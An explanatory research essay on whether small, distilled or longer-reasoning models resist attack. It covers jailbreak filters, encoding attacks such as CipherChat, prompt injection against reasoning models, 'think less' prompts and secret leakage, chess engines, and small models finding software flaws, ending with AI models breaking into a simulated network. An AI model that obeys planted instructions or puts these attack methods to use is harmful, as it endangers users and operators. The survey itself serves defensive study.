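Lee and colleagues tested the student and teacher filters on messages from several well-known jailbreak methods, and both detected most of the messages. They don't describe tuning any of these attacks to the filter. Even the method called "Adaptive Attacks" adapts to the chatbot, not the filter. An attacker facing a filter would want a message that gets past both the filter and the chatbot, and a message designed only to fool the chatbot may still look suspicious to the filter.

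Their red-teaming experiment was a harder test of the filter. They trained a program to write requests that draw harmful answers from a chatbot, with a small filter as the judge, and then checked the results with Llama Guard 3.

| Judge during training | Average score from that judge | Average score from Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, 110 million parameters | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa-R4, 125 million parameters | 0.84 | 0.00 |
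| HarmAug student, 435 million parameters | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With the two older filters, the program learned to write requests that the filter scored as harmful but Llama Guard 3 did not. It found no such gap in the HarmAug student, which is good evidence that the student's judgements are harder to exploit. But this program was rewarded for setting the filter off, while a real attacker wants to get harmful messages past it. A filter could do well against the program and still miss many disguised requests.

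Both the student and the teacher failed on CipherChat, which encodes harmful text as numerical character codes, with AUPRCs below 0.5. Lee and colleagues then trained both filters for another 200 steps on a mixture of CipherChat and WildGuardMix. The student's AUPRC rose above 0.9 on CipherChat and stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix. The teacher took about twice as long to train and still had difficulty with CipherChat.

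This is a practical advantage for small filters, since a developer can update one quickly when a new attack appears. But the CipherChat set had only 25 pairs of requests and answers, so the result doesn't show whether the student would recognise another code.

### Whether students keep what their training data exercises

One explanation for these results is that a student keeps the abilities its training data exercises and may lose, or never acquire, the rest. The R1 students trained mostly on maths and code and became good at both but learned little about resisting attack. Training one of them on a thousand examples about jailbreaks then made it much safer. Zhang and colleagues also improved the safety of R1 and all six students by training them on about 50,000 examples of safety and reasoning, with no marked loss of reasoning ability. The small filter learned to judge the kinds of message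 in its training data but failed on coded text until it was trained on some.

Data on the right subject isn't enough by itself. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, refusals to 1,000 jailbreaks barely helped, while refusals with explanations helped a lot. The teacher mattered too, since explanations from the student itself did almost nothing. A better account is that the examples have to show the student what to do under attack. For a reasoning model, this seems to include the reasoning that leads to a refusal.

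The R1 students are limited evidence of what distillation preserves, because R1 was easy to misuse. They may have been unsafe because their training data left out safe behaviour that R1 was capable of, or because R1 had little resistance to pass on. To separate these causes, researchers could distil two students from a teacher that strongly resists attack, include safety examples in only one student's data, and run a new adaptive attack on each.

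## Whether computing longer at the moment of use can replace size

A small network takes little computation to run, so its owner can run it many more times before choosing an answer. Researchers call computation at this stage inference-time compute. A game program uses it to look ahead, and a language model uses it to reason before answering. The best-known success of this approach is in chess. The program Stockfish uses a network that takes much less computation to run than the one in Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish's network was trained partly on evaluations from Leela's, and Stockfish has repeatedly beaten Leela in matches.

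Both programs are open-source and far stronger than any human. Leela follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero and learned by playing against itself. Until August 2020, Stockfish had no neural network and scored positions with rules that experts had written by hand. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* presents the network as an alternative to those rules. Stockfish's developers removed all the handwritten rules in version 16.1.

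### A network built for small changes

Stockfish's network gives each position a single score. Goucher (2021), in *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, explains why it is so fast. Its inputs are yes-or-no facts, such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3", with 41,024 possible facts for each player's king. For every true fact, the first layer adds a column of 256 weights to a running total. That layer has 10.5 million parameters (41,024 × 256), while the next three have about 17,500 in total.

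Computing a running total from scratch takes up to 30 column additions, one for each piece other than the kings. But an ordinary move makes one fact false and another true, so the program subtracts one column and adds one. A capture takes one more subtraction, and only a king move requires recomputing the total from scratch. This is why the design is called an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE.

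For an ordinary move, updating both lists takes about 1,000 additions, and the small layers take about 35,000 operations. A conventional network with 10.5 million parameters would need around 21 million operations.

The network has since grown. A later version of Stockfish's *nnue architecture* source code has a first layer 3,072 numbers wide. With 22,528 inputs per king, this implies about 69 million parameters, but probably only 100,000 to 200,000 operations per position. Stockfish 18 and 19 changed the inputs again, so the current parameter count will differ.

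Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that Leela's BT4 network has 191 million parameters. That is less than three times Stockfish's 69 million, but BT4 uses all of its layers on every position.

| | Stockfish | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10.5 million (2021), later about 69 million | 191 million (BT4, 2024) |
| Operations per position | about 36,000 (2021), later 100,000 to 200,000 (estimates) | 7.6 billion |
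| Positions per second | 50 million (2021), over 500 million on the fastest machines (2026) | 40,000 (2021) |
| Search | Alpha–beta | Monte Carlo tree search |

So "small" describes Stockfish's network much better in computation than in parameters.

### Two ways to look ahead

Alpha–beta search saves time by skipping moves that can't affect the decision. Suppose Stockfish has found that move A leaves it slightly ahead, and then finds that the opponent can answer move B by winning Stockfish's queen. It doesn't need to examine the opponent's other replies to B, because B is already worse than A.

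With 30 legal moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) means 30⁸, or about 656 billion, final positions. If the search tries the best moves first, alpha–beta has to examine only about 2 × 30⁴, or 1.6 million, of them. That takes about a thirtieth of a second at 50 million positions per second and about 40 seconds at 40,000. Stockfish also skips many moves that merely look bad, which lets it search much deeper than this calculation suggests.

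Like KataGo's, Leela's network outputs move probabilities as well as an evaluation, and its search uses both. In the basic form of this search, which comes from AlphaZero, each step follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through the move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the current position, and c is a constant. The search explores a move if its average evaluation is high, or if the network gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. Leela therefore examines far fewer positions but chooses them more carefully.

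A larger network isn't necessarily better for Leela either. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, smaller networks evaluate more positions per second but stop improving earlier in training.

Stockfish's network takes less computation per position than BT4, and Stockfish seems to make up for this by evaluating far more positions, not by computing more in total. Running BT4 on 40,000 positions takes about 300 trillion operations, while running Stockfish's network on 500 million takes perhaps 50 to 100 trillion. The comparison is rough because the speeds come from different years and machines.

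### Training on Leela's judgements

Stockfish searched millions of positions, and its first networks learned to predict the resulting scores without searching. In June 2021, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* announced that Stockfish had begun using a network trained on Leela's data. For version 14, released soon afterwards, Stockfish's developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish.

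Leela's share has since grown. The January 2026 announcement of Stockfish 18 mentions over 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. This is distillation with a score as the target instead of a set of probabilities, and it uses a very large amount of data for a network of this size.

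Against version 13, Stockfish 14 won four times as many game pairs as it lost. But the developers had also enlarged and redesigned the network and improved the search, so the result doesn't show how much Leela's data contributed.

The student probably evaluates a single position no better than its teacher does. Goucher describes the network as an approximation that takes little compute, and points out that the 2021 version didn't account for whether a player could still castle. The search has to correct such mistakes by looking further ahead.

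### The match results

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a 100-game final. In 2025, Stockfish beat Leela 57.5 to 42.5 in the Season 28 final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. Chessdom also lists Stockfish's earlier wins in the final, and the table shows some of those against Leela.

| Season | Stockfish's evaluation | Stockfish–Leela | Draws |
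|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | Handwritten | 50.5–49.5 | 81 |
| 18 (2020) | Handwritten | 53.5–46.5 | 61 |
| 19 (2020) | Network trained on Stockfish's scores | 54.5–45.5 | 73 |
| 20 (2020–21) | Network trained on Stockfish's scores | 53–47 | 78 |
| 21 (2021) | Network also trained on Leela's scores | 56–44 | 74 |
| 25 (2023) | Network also trained on Leela's scores | 52–48 | 50 |
| 27 (2024–25) | Network also trained on Leela's scores | 58.5–41.5 | 47 |
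| 28 (2025) | Network also trained on Leela's scores | 57.5–42.5 | 43 |

One match of this length can't measure a small difference precisely. Leela, using BT4, lost the Season 26 final to Stockfish by 57 to 43, and the Leela Chess Zero project estimates Stockfish's lead from that match at 49 rating points, with a margin of error of 49. Stockfish's long run of wins is much better evidence of its lead.

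In 2026 Leela didn't reach the Season 29 final, in which Stockfish beat Reckless, another program that combines alpha–beta search with a network that takes little compute to run, by 59 to 41. Earlier that season Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish, but over few games, according to a post in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026).

The table also shows that the matches are weak evidence about distillation. Stockfish beat Leela twice without a neural network, although Leela won the title in Season 17. The margin barely changed when Stockfish added a network in 2020 or Leela's data in 2021, but Leela was also improving. A better test would be a match between two copies of Stockfish with the same network design and search, one trained on Leela's scores and the other on Stockfish's own.

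Even whole programs are difficult to compare, because Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela on graphics chips, and there is no obvious way to make their hardware equal. Uski (2026), in *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*, estimates that Leela's eight graphics cards cost about €20,000 and that a €500 processor would give Stockfish equal performance. This is one forum user's guess, and TCEC gives Stockfish a far more powerful machine than a €500 processor.

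The organisers also choose the openings, since two programs this strong would otherwise draw nearly every game. Each program plays both sides of an opening, so neither gets only the better positions, but the choice of openings may still favour one style of play. In *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the grandmaster Sadler describes sharp openings in which Stockfish's tactical calculation was exceptional, while Leela often did well by slowly gaining space. However, Stockfish lost one game from a sharp opening after winning Leela's queen for three pieces.

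### Distilling search into a larger network

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried the reverse in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to play chess without looking ahead, using Stockfish 16 with search as the teacher.

Stockfish evaluated each legal move for 50 milliseconds in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,900 days. The student network learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

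The table gives ratings from a tournament among the programs. On this kind of scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. "Network only" means the program scores the position after each legal move and searches no further.

| Player | Search | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | None | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million | None | 2259 | 94.5% |
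| Student, 270 million | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, network only | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, network only | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 (the teacher) | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The largest student reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people, so a network can learn to do much of what search does. But it was rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, for an expected score of about 9% against it. Doubling the student's size from 136 million parameters added just 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may take a better design or training method rather than a larger network.

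Search added more points than size did, for a smaller increase in computation. Leela's 400 simulations take about 13 times as much computation as scoring the 30 or so legal moves once, and they added 440 points. Making the student 30 times larger added 274. The networks and training differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but AlphaZero gained a similar 478 points from the same amount of search.

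The two Stockfish rows show how much playing strength depends on how search time is divided among moves. Both versions take about 1.5 seconds per position, but the teacher spends equal time on every move, while the other version can drop bad moves early and is 224 points stronger.

A better design can also replace size. Without search, BT2, an 82-million-parameter transformer, played 123 points better than Leela's strongest convolutional network, which has 195 million parameters and takes three times as much computation. BT4 was 270 points better than the convolutional network. According to Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), BT4 also solves more puzzles than the 270-million-parameter student.

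### Strong play and resistance to attack

None of Stockfish's opponents in these matches had trained to exploit its particular weaknesses. KataGo was also superhuman at Go, yet it lost most of its games to an opponent trained to exploit it, even with ten million search steps per move. Alpha–beta search might make Stockfish harder to exploit because it finds most short tactical tricks, but it could miss a weakness that shows only after dozens of moves.

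One known candidate for a weakness in Stockfish is its handling of fortresses, defensive arrangements that the stronger side can't break through. In one game that Sadler describes, Stockfish's score for its own position kept rising after Leela had built a fortress. That version still had handwritten rules, but the announcement of Stockfish 18 lists better evaluation of fortresses among its improvements, so the problem evidently lasted long after Stockfish adopted neural networks. An attacker could try to steer towards fortresses, although this would only save draws, not win games. Training on Leela's scores may also pass on Leela's mistakes. To test any of this, researchers would need to train an attacker against Stockfish, as they did with KataGo.

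### Longer reasoning as a defence

Language models face deliberate attacks more often than chess programs do. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps models resist them. Barak, one of the lead authors, had argued in 2022 that robustness doesn't simply come with scale. The study used two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, with no adversarial training for these tasks, and varied only how much reasoning the models were asked to do.

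In the main task, a model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One attack filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a program that revised the attack text after each failure, up to 25 times. A third used the model's gradients to optimise the numbers that represent text inside the model, which an outside attacker can't normally do.

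Most of these attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The same happened when a web page contained planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". Longer reasoning also helped against the gradient attack, but a strong enough version still worked.

Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. At each of five reasoning levels, the attackers worked until they had 20 successful prompts. The researchers then replayed those prompts at the other levels.

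| Level of reasoning | Success of replayed prompts | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

Attacks took roughly twice as much work at the highest reasoning level, but the attackers still succeeded. The middle three levels were about equally hard to attack directly, and the smaller differences could be due to chance because there were only 20 successes at each level.

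Longer reasoning didn't help much when the rule was unclear. The attacking program often removed the harmful intent from a request and asked for similar information in neutral terms. It succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of these answers broke no policy, so the scoring program misjudged them. That is plausible for some of the answers, but a person with bad intentions could still use the information.

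Attackers can also target the model's reasoning. A "think less" prompt shortened the model's reasoning and made attacks more successful, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to this than o1-preview. This vulnerability is especially worrying for a small model that depends on long reasoning to make up for its size. Very long reasoning could also be a bad sign. At all but the lowest level of reasoning effort, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

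### Tests on smaller open models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea again on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including some of the distilled R1 students. They set reasoning limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning, and when it reached the limit they made it answer.

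With the longest reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from 35% with the shortest. It withheld a secret contained in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Harmful requests were again the exception, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 refusing about 70% of them at every reasoning length.

These gains count only the final answer. If the attacker can read the reasoning, as with most open models, every extra token is another chance for something harmful or secret to appear. If each token has a chance p of doing this, the chance that it happens at least once in L tokens is

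1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning itself, the resistance of the 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. This matters little if the attacker only wants to change the final answer, but a secret has leaked as soon as it appears in the reasoning.

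Some models can use other software while they reason, so a harmful action can take effect before any final answer, even if the reasoning is hidden. In a simulation of this, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

Wu and colleagues used ready-made attacks, so an adaptive attacker might have done better. *SecInfer* (2025) reports less encouraging results for planted instructions, against which existing ways of using extra computation gave only limited protection.

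None of these experiments compared a small model that reasons for longer with a large one that reasons briefly, using the same total computation. A 7-billion-parameter model can write about 4,600 tokens with the computation a 32-billion-parameter model needs to write 1,000. It is still unknown which would perform better under attack when both use equal computation.

### What the extra reasoning has to work with

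Zaremba and colleagues found much smaller gains for altered images than for text. The attack success rate on a version of o1 that accepts images fell only from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) think this is because a model has to perceive an altered image reasonably well before it can reason about it. If so, extra computation should help most in models that already have some robustness.

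The test used 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool chatbots. Three of the five models share the LLaVA design but had different amounts of adversarial training. The other two are much larger and chose from 1,000 possible answers instead of 30, so their gains, but not their raw scores, can be compared with those of the LLaVA models.

| Model | Original pictures: no reasoning → reasoning | Attacked pictures: no reasoning → reasoning |
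|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no adversarial training | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| LLaVA, light adversarial training | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| LLaVA, heavy adversarial training | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

Reasoning helped the two adversarially trained models about as much on attacked pictures as on the originals. The other three models, including the two largest, gained about 5 to 6 points less on attacked pictures than on the originals. With only 200 pictures, the differences between the LLaVA models' gains could partly be due to chance.

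An attack with full access to the weights gave a clearer result. The attacker altered a picture to make the model name the wrong shape, colour or texture. McDonald and colleagues defended against this by instructing the model to rely on a written description over the picture, and they increased computation by repeating the description up to five times. The heavily trained model then withstood an average of 63 attack steps, up from 25 without the defence. The model without adversarial training improved only from 6.2 steps to 7.4.

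The lightly trained model gained little under that attack, from 6.7 steps to 9.2. When the attacker could change each pixel only a quarter as much, the number rose from about 19 steps to 27. So even light adversarial training made the extra computation useful, as long as the attack wasn't much stronger than those used in training.

McDonald and colleagues also tested a 20-billion-parameter model built for long reasoning. At first, thousands of extra reasoning tokens per picture protected it little. After they lightly adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images, longer reasoning made it significantly more robust.

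## Small models in the search for software flaws

A model that takes little computation to run is most useful when there is a lot of material to search. Attackers and defenders looking for software flaws often search projects with hundreds of thousands of files.

### Stages of the work

Finding and fixing a flaw involves several kinds of work, and a small model may be good enough for only some of them:

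1. Searching a codebase means choosing which code to examine closely. A small model can afford to read everything, but it may lose the thread when a flaw involves several files.
2. Recognising a flaw means seeing what is wrong with a given piece of code. Many flaws repeat well-known mistakes, so even a small model has probably seen plenty of examples.
3. Rejecting false alarms means working out exactly what the code does, because safe code can look very much like unsafe code.
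4. Showing that the flaw matters means demonstrating that an outsider could reach it and do harm. This can take a long chain of steps, and one error can spoil the rest.
5. Repairing the flaw means removing it without breaking anything else.

False alarms are a serious problem because flaws are rare. Suppose that 10 of a program's 10,000 functions (the separate blocks of code that make it up) contain a flaw. A model that finds all 10 but also flags 20% of the sound functions produces about 2,000 false alarms, or 200 for each flaw it finds. A model that finds only 7 but flags 1% of the sound functions produces about 100, or 14 for each flaw it finds.

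Attackers can probably tolerate more false alarms than defenders can, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and can test suspected flaws on a private copy of the software. Defenders often have to persuade a busy maintainer to read each report.

### AISLE's test

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system FreeBSD was 17 years old, and another in OpenBSD, a similar system, was 27 years old.

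The security firm AISLE responded the same day. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder and chief scientist, Fort, asked eight other models to assess the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, in a single request and without tools. All eight recognised the flaw. One was GPT-OSS-20b, which costs $0.11 per million tokens and has about 21 billion parameters, of which it uses only 3.6 billion for any one token. Another was the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

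The OpenBSD flaw was harder to recognise, and larger models did not always do better. GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, identified the whole problem. DeepSeek-R1 missed an essential part of it, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 classified the code as sound.

Fort also tested more than 25 models on a false alarm, a short program that seemed to pass a user's text to a database unsafely but actually discarded it first. GPT-OSS-20b detected this, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every GPT-4.1 model did not. Fort describes the pattern as nearly the reverse of what size would predict. That seems too strong, because several of the smallest commercial models also failed, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were right every time. Fort first ran this test in May 2025, and newer Claude models pass it.

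Fort concludes that the model matters less than the system around it, which selects where to look, checks the findings and deals with maintainers. Fort argues that with a good system, cheap models can scan everything, and that this coverage makes up for their lower ability. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells such a system, which can use models from different developers. It also has relevant experience, having found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects at the time.

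### What the test left out

Fort gave the models the flawed function, so they didn't have to search for it. They also received an explanation of which data came from the network, and sometimes a hint about what to consider. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on how well the models would do at searching a whole codebase, but points out that a well-designed system would isolate suspicious functions before passing them to a model. However, such a system would also isolate many harmless functions, and the original FreeBSD test included none.

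After publication, Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then tested several models three times on each version. The table gives the results for four of these models, along with Fort's grades for the OpenBSD flaw.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Recognised the FreeBSD flaw | Judged the repaired code safe | Rejected the false alarm | OpenBSD grade |
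|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 21 billion (3.6 billion) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 | C |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion (all) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | F |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 117 billion (5.1 billion) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | A+ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 | B− |

GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek-R1 reported a flaw in both versions every time. They had explained the original flaw correctly, so they weren't just guessing, but a maintainer couldn't tell from their verdicts whether the code still needed fixing. Fort takes this as further evidence that the surrounding system is essential, since it has to catch these errors. "Eight out of eight" is therefore also weak evidence of how useful the models would be in a real search.

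Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how well five models could find a flaw when given a whole file or only the relevant function. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, so it too has an interest in the outcome. It gave the models a plain request to find the vulnerability and ran each test eight times. With the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 identified the flaw in two runs. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed to the right function in seven, but only after reporting something else. The other three almost always missed the flaw. With only the relevant function, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 recognised the flaw in all eight runs, and the open model Qwen 3.6 Plus did about as well in six of its runs.

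Narrowing the search therefore made a much larger difference than the choice among the better models. Semgrep attributes AISLE's result to hints that pointed to the flaw, but its own single-function results suggest that capable models didn't need such hints to find the FreeBSD flaw. Semgrep tested none of AISLE's small models, so its results can't show whether they would have done worse on whole files. Unlike Mythos Preview, the models Semgrep tested also couldn't run code to check suspected flaws.

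### Comparisons by size

Several studies from the second half of 2026 allow better comparisons because they test different-sized models from one family in the same surrounding program.

In July, AISLE published a larger test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten small or cheap models the files containing 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had found. Each model made four passes, and another model checked whether its reports described the right flaw. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a published description of a flaw and asked them to trace it through a complete codebase, from where outside data enters to where it does harm. The hardest cases had the longest paths. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave models only a general type of weakness and asked which files in a codebase contained it. It scored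 the answers by F1, the combination of precision and recall used earlier for safety filters.

| Task | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise flaws in given files (Simecek and colleagues) | GPT-OSS 20B: 40 of 95 | GPT-OSS 120B: 52 of 95 |
| Trace flaws with long paths (Ji and colleagues) | Qwen3.5 9B: 0 of 31 | Qwen3.5 27B: 4 of 31 |
| Find the right files (Priyanshu and colleagues) | Qwen3.5 9B: F1 of 0.043 | Qwen3.5 27B: F1 of 0.091 |
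| Find the right files (Priyanshu and colleagues) | Qwen3.5 27B: F1 of 0.091 | Qwen3.5 122B: F1 of 0.091 |
| Find the right files (Priyanshu and colleagues) | GPT-OSS 20B: F1 of 0.070 | GPT-OSS 120B: F1 of 0.069 |

Larger models did better in the first three rows but not in the last two. The two GPT-OSS models differ almost sixfold in size but only 1.4-fold in the parameters they use per token, so their running costs differ less than their sizes. In the tracing task, the 2- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models succeeded only on the easy cases, where the 4-billion model beat the 9-billion one. Longer paths seem to need larger models, but the evidence is only a handful of successes.

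The surrounding program mattered at least as much in that study. On the same 31 hard cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 7 flaws when run in one agent program and 3 when run in another.

Differences between model families can also matter more than size. Mistral Small 4, with 119 billion parameters, found at most 38 of AISLE's 95 flaws, slightly fewer than GPT-OSS 20B. The best of the ten models, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65, but its size isn't public.

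With cheap models, four passes found an average of 12 to 20 more flaws than one. Twelve passes shared among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes by GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 for $128. This supports Fort's argument about coverage, at least at equal cost. But with the fullest version of the program, all ten models together missed 11 flaws, 9 of them in C, the language of much basic infrastructure. Simecek and colleagues included no leading model for comparison and didn't measure false alarms. The test also covered only flaws that AISLE's system had already found, which may favour similar systems.

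### Training a small model for the job

Specialised training mattered much more than size in the file-finding test. Antares-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to locate flaws, scored an F1 of 0.223. GPT-5.5 scored 0.229 at its highest reasoning setting, and GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters, scored 0.186. Even the 350-million-parameter Antares beat most of the general-purpose models. Running it on all 500 tasks cost $0.60, compared with $141 for GPT-5.5.

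Priyanshu and colleagues then showed the models the repaired codebases, where the expected answer was to report nothing. Antares-3B named at least one file in 97% of them, and GPT-5.5 in 72%. Some of these reports could be correct, since a repaired codebase may contain another flaw of the same type, but a tool that almost always reports something is no use for deciding whether code is safe. Training had made the small model about as good as a leading one at searching, but had not taught it when to report nothing.

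In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a small model despite the same weakness. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored a flawed function above a harmless one 73% of the time, but above its own repaired version only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They therefore used the model only to rank suspicious code that fixed rules had picked out, and stronger models and people checked the top of the list. The search covered more than 4,000 projects and led to 187 confirmed flaws.

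The small model's own contribution was modest. In a test on 75 known flaws, it ranked 16 in the top 25 on their lists, compared with about 11 for a random order. Most of the others never reached the model because the fixed rules hadn't picked them out. The researchers think system design matters more than model size, but say they didn't test this directly. They also didn't record the cost of checking, so the total saving is unknown.

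### A search from start to finish

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, came closer to a complete search. They ran 24 combinations of model and agent program on a working codebase whose flaws weren't yet public, so the models couldn't have memorised reports of them. They used a simple scan to choose the files, then each model investigated them and rechecked its own findings, and a further review confirmed or rejected the results.

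| Model | Confirmed flaws per run | Share of reports not confirmed | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion parameters | 96 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion | 55.5 | 20.7% | $0.23 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |

Qwen 3.8 found as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol for less than half the cost, though with slightly more false reports. Gemma 4, which is slightly larger than Qwen 3.8, found less than a quarter as many flaws. At this scale, how developers train a model evidently matters far more than small differences in size.

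Better instructions and a map of how the code's functions connect helped weaker models most. With both, Gemma 4 went from 13 confirmed flaws per run to 25.5, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 80. This help can partly make up for a weak model, but Gemma 4 still found less than a third as many flaws as GPT-5.5. Even the best model found only 60% of the 265 flaws that the models found between them.

None of these comparisons scored repairs, so they don't show whether small models can repair flaws. The best-known example of a model doing so involved a leading model. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its specialised models had found and confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and written repairs for them in a single run, at about $1,280 per flaw.

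### Whether these small models are distilled

Little of this evidence tests distillation. Fort doesn't say whether any of the eight models learned from a larger one, and DeepSeek-R1 is the teacher of the distilled models discussed earlier. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) tested whether models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, could tell flawed functions from their repaired versions. The distilled model was right about both versions in 29% of pairs, which matched the best 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, but guessing at random on each version would give 25%. A small model can easily match a larger one when both score close to chance, so the result is weak evidence that distillation preserves this ability.

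### Breaking into a whole network

The strongest recent evidence for large, advanced models comes from a longer task. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the builders had hardened the network and planted no route through it. The models had to gain control of its research section without login details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had expected the test to last much longer.

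The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no person or AI system defending it. Some Windows protections were off, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no real users. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the same test, so these conditions alone don't explain the newer models' success.

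In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, GPT-5.6 Sol found about as many flaws as a 27-billion-parameter model, which suggests that finding flaws and breaking into a network require rather different abilities. One reason may be that small differences in reliability add up over a long task. AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps. If every step had to work the first time, a model with a 99% chance of success at each step would finish 72% of the time, and one with a 95% chance would finish 19% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, but they must first detect the mistake.

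Zero Energy can't show how much of the improvement comes from size. The models' sizes aren't public, and a newer model may also have better data, training or reasoning. The better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also cheaper to use. Its typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, up from three. The two versions were saved states of one model, presumably of the same size. With so few runs, the difference could be chance.

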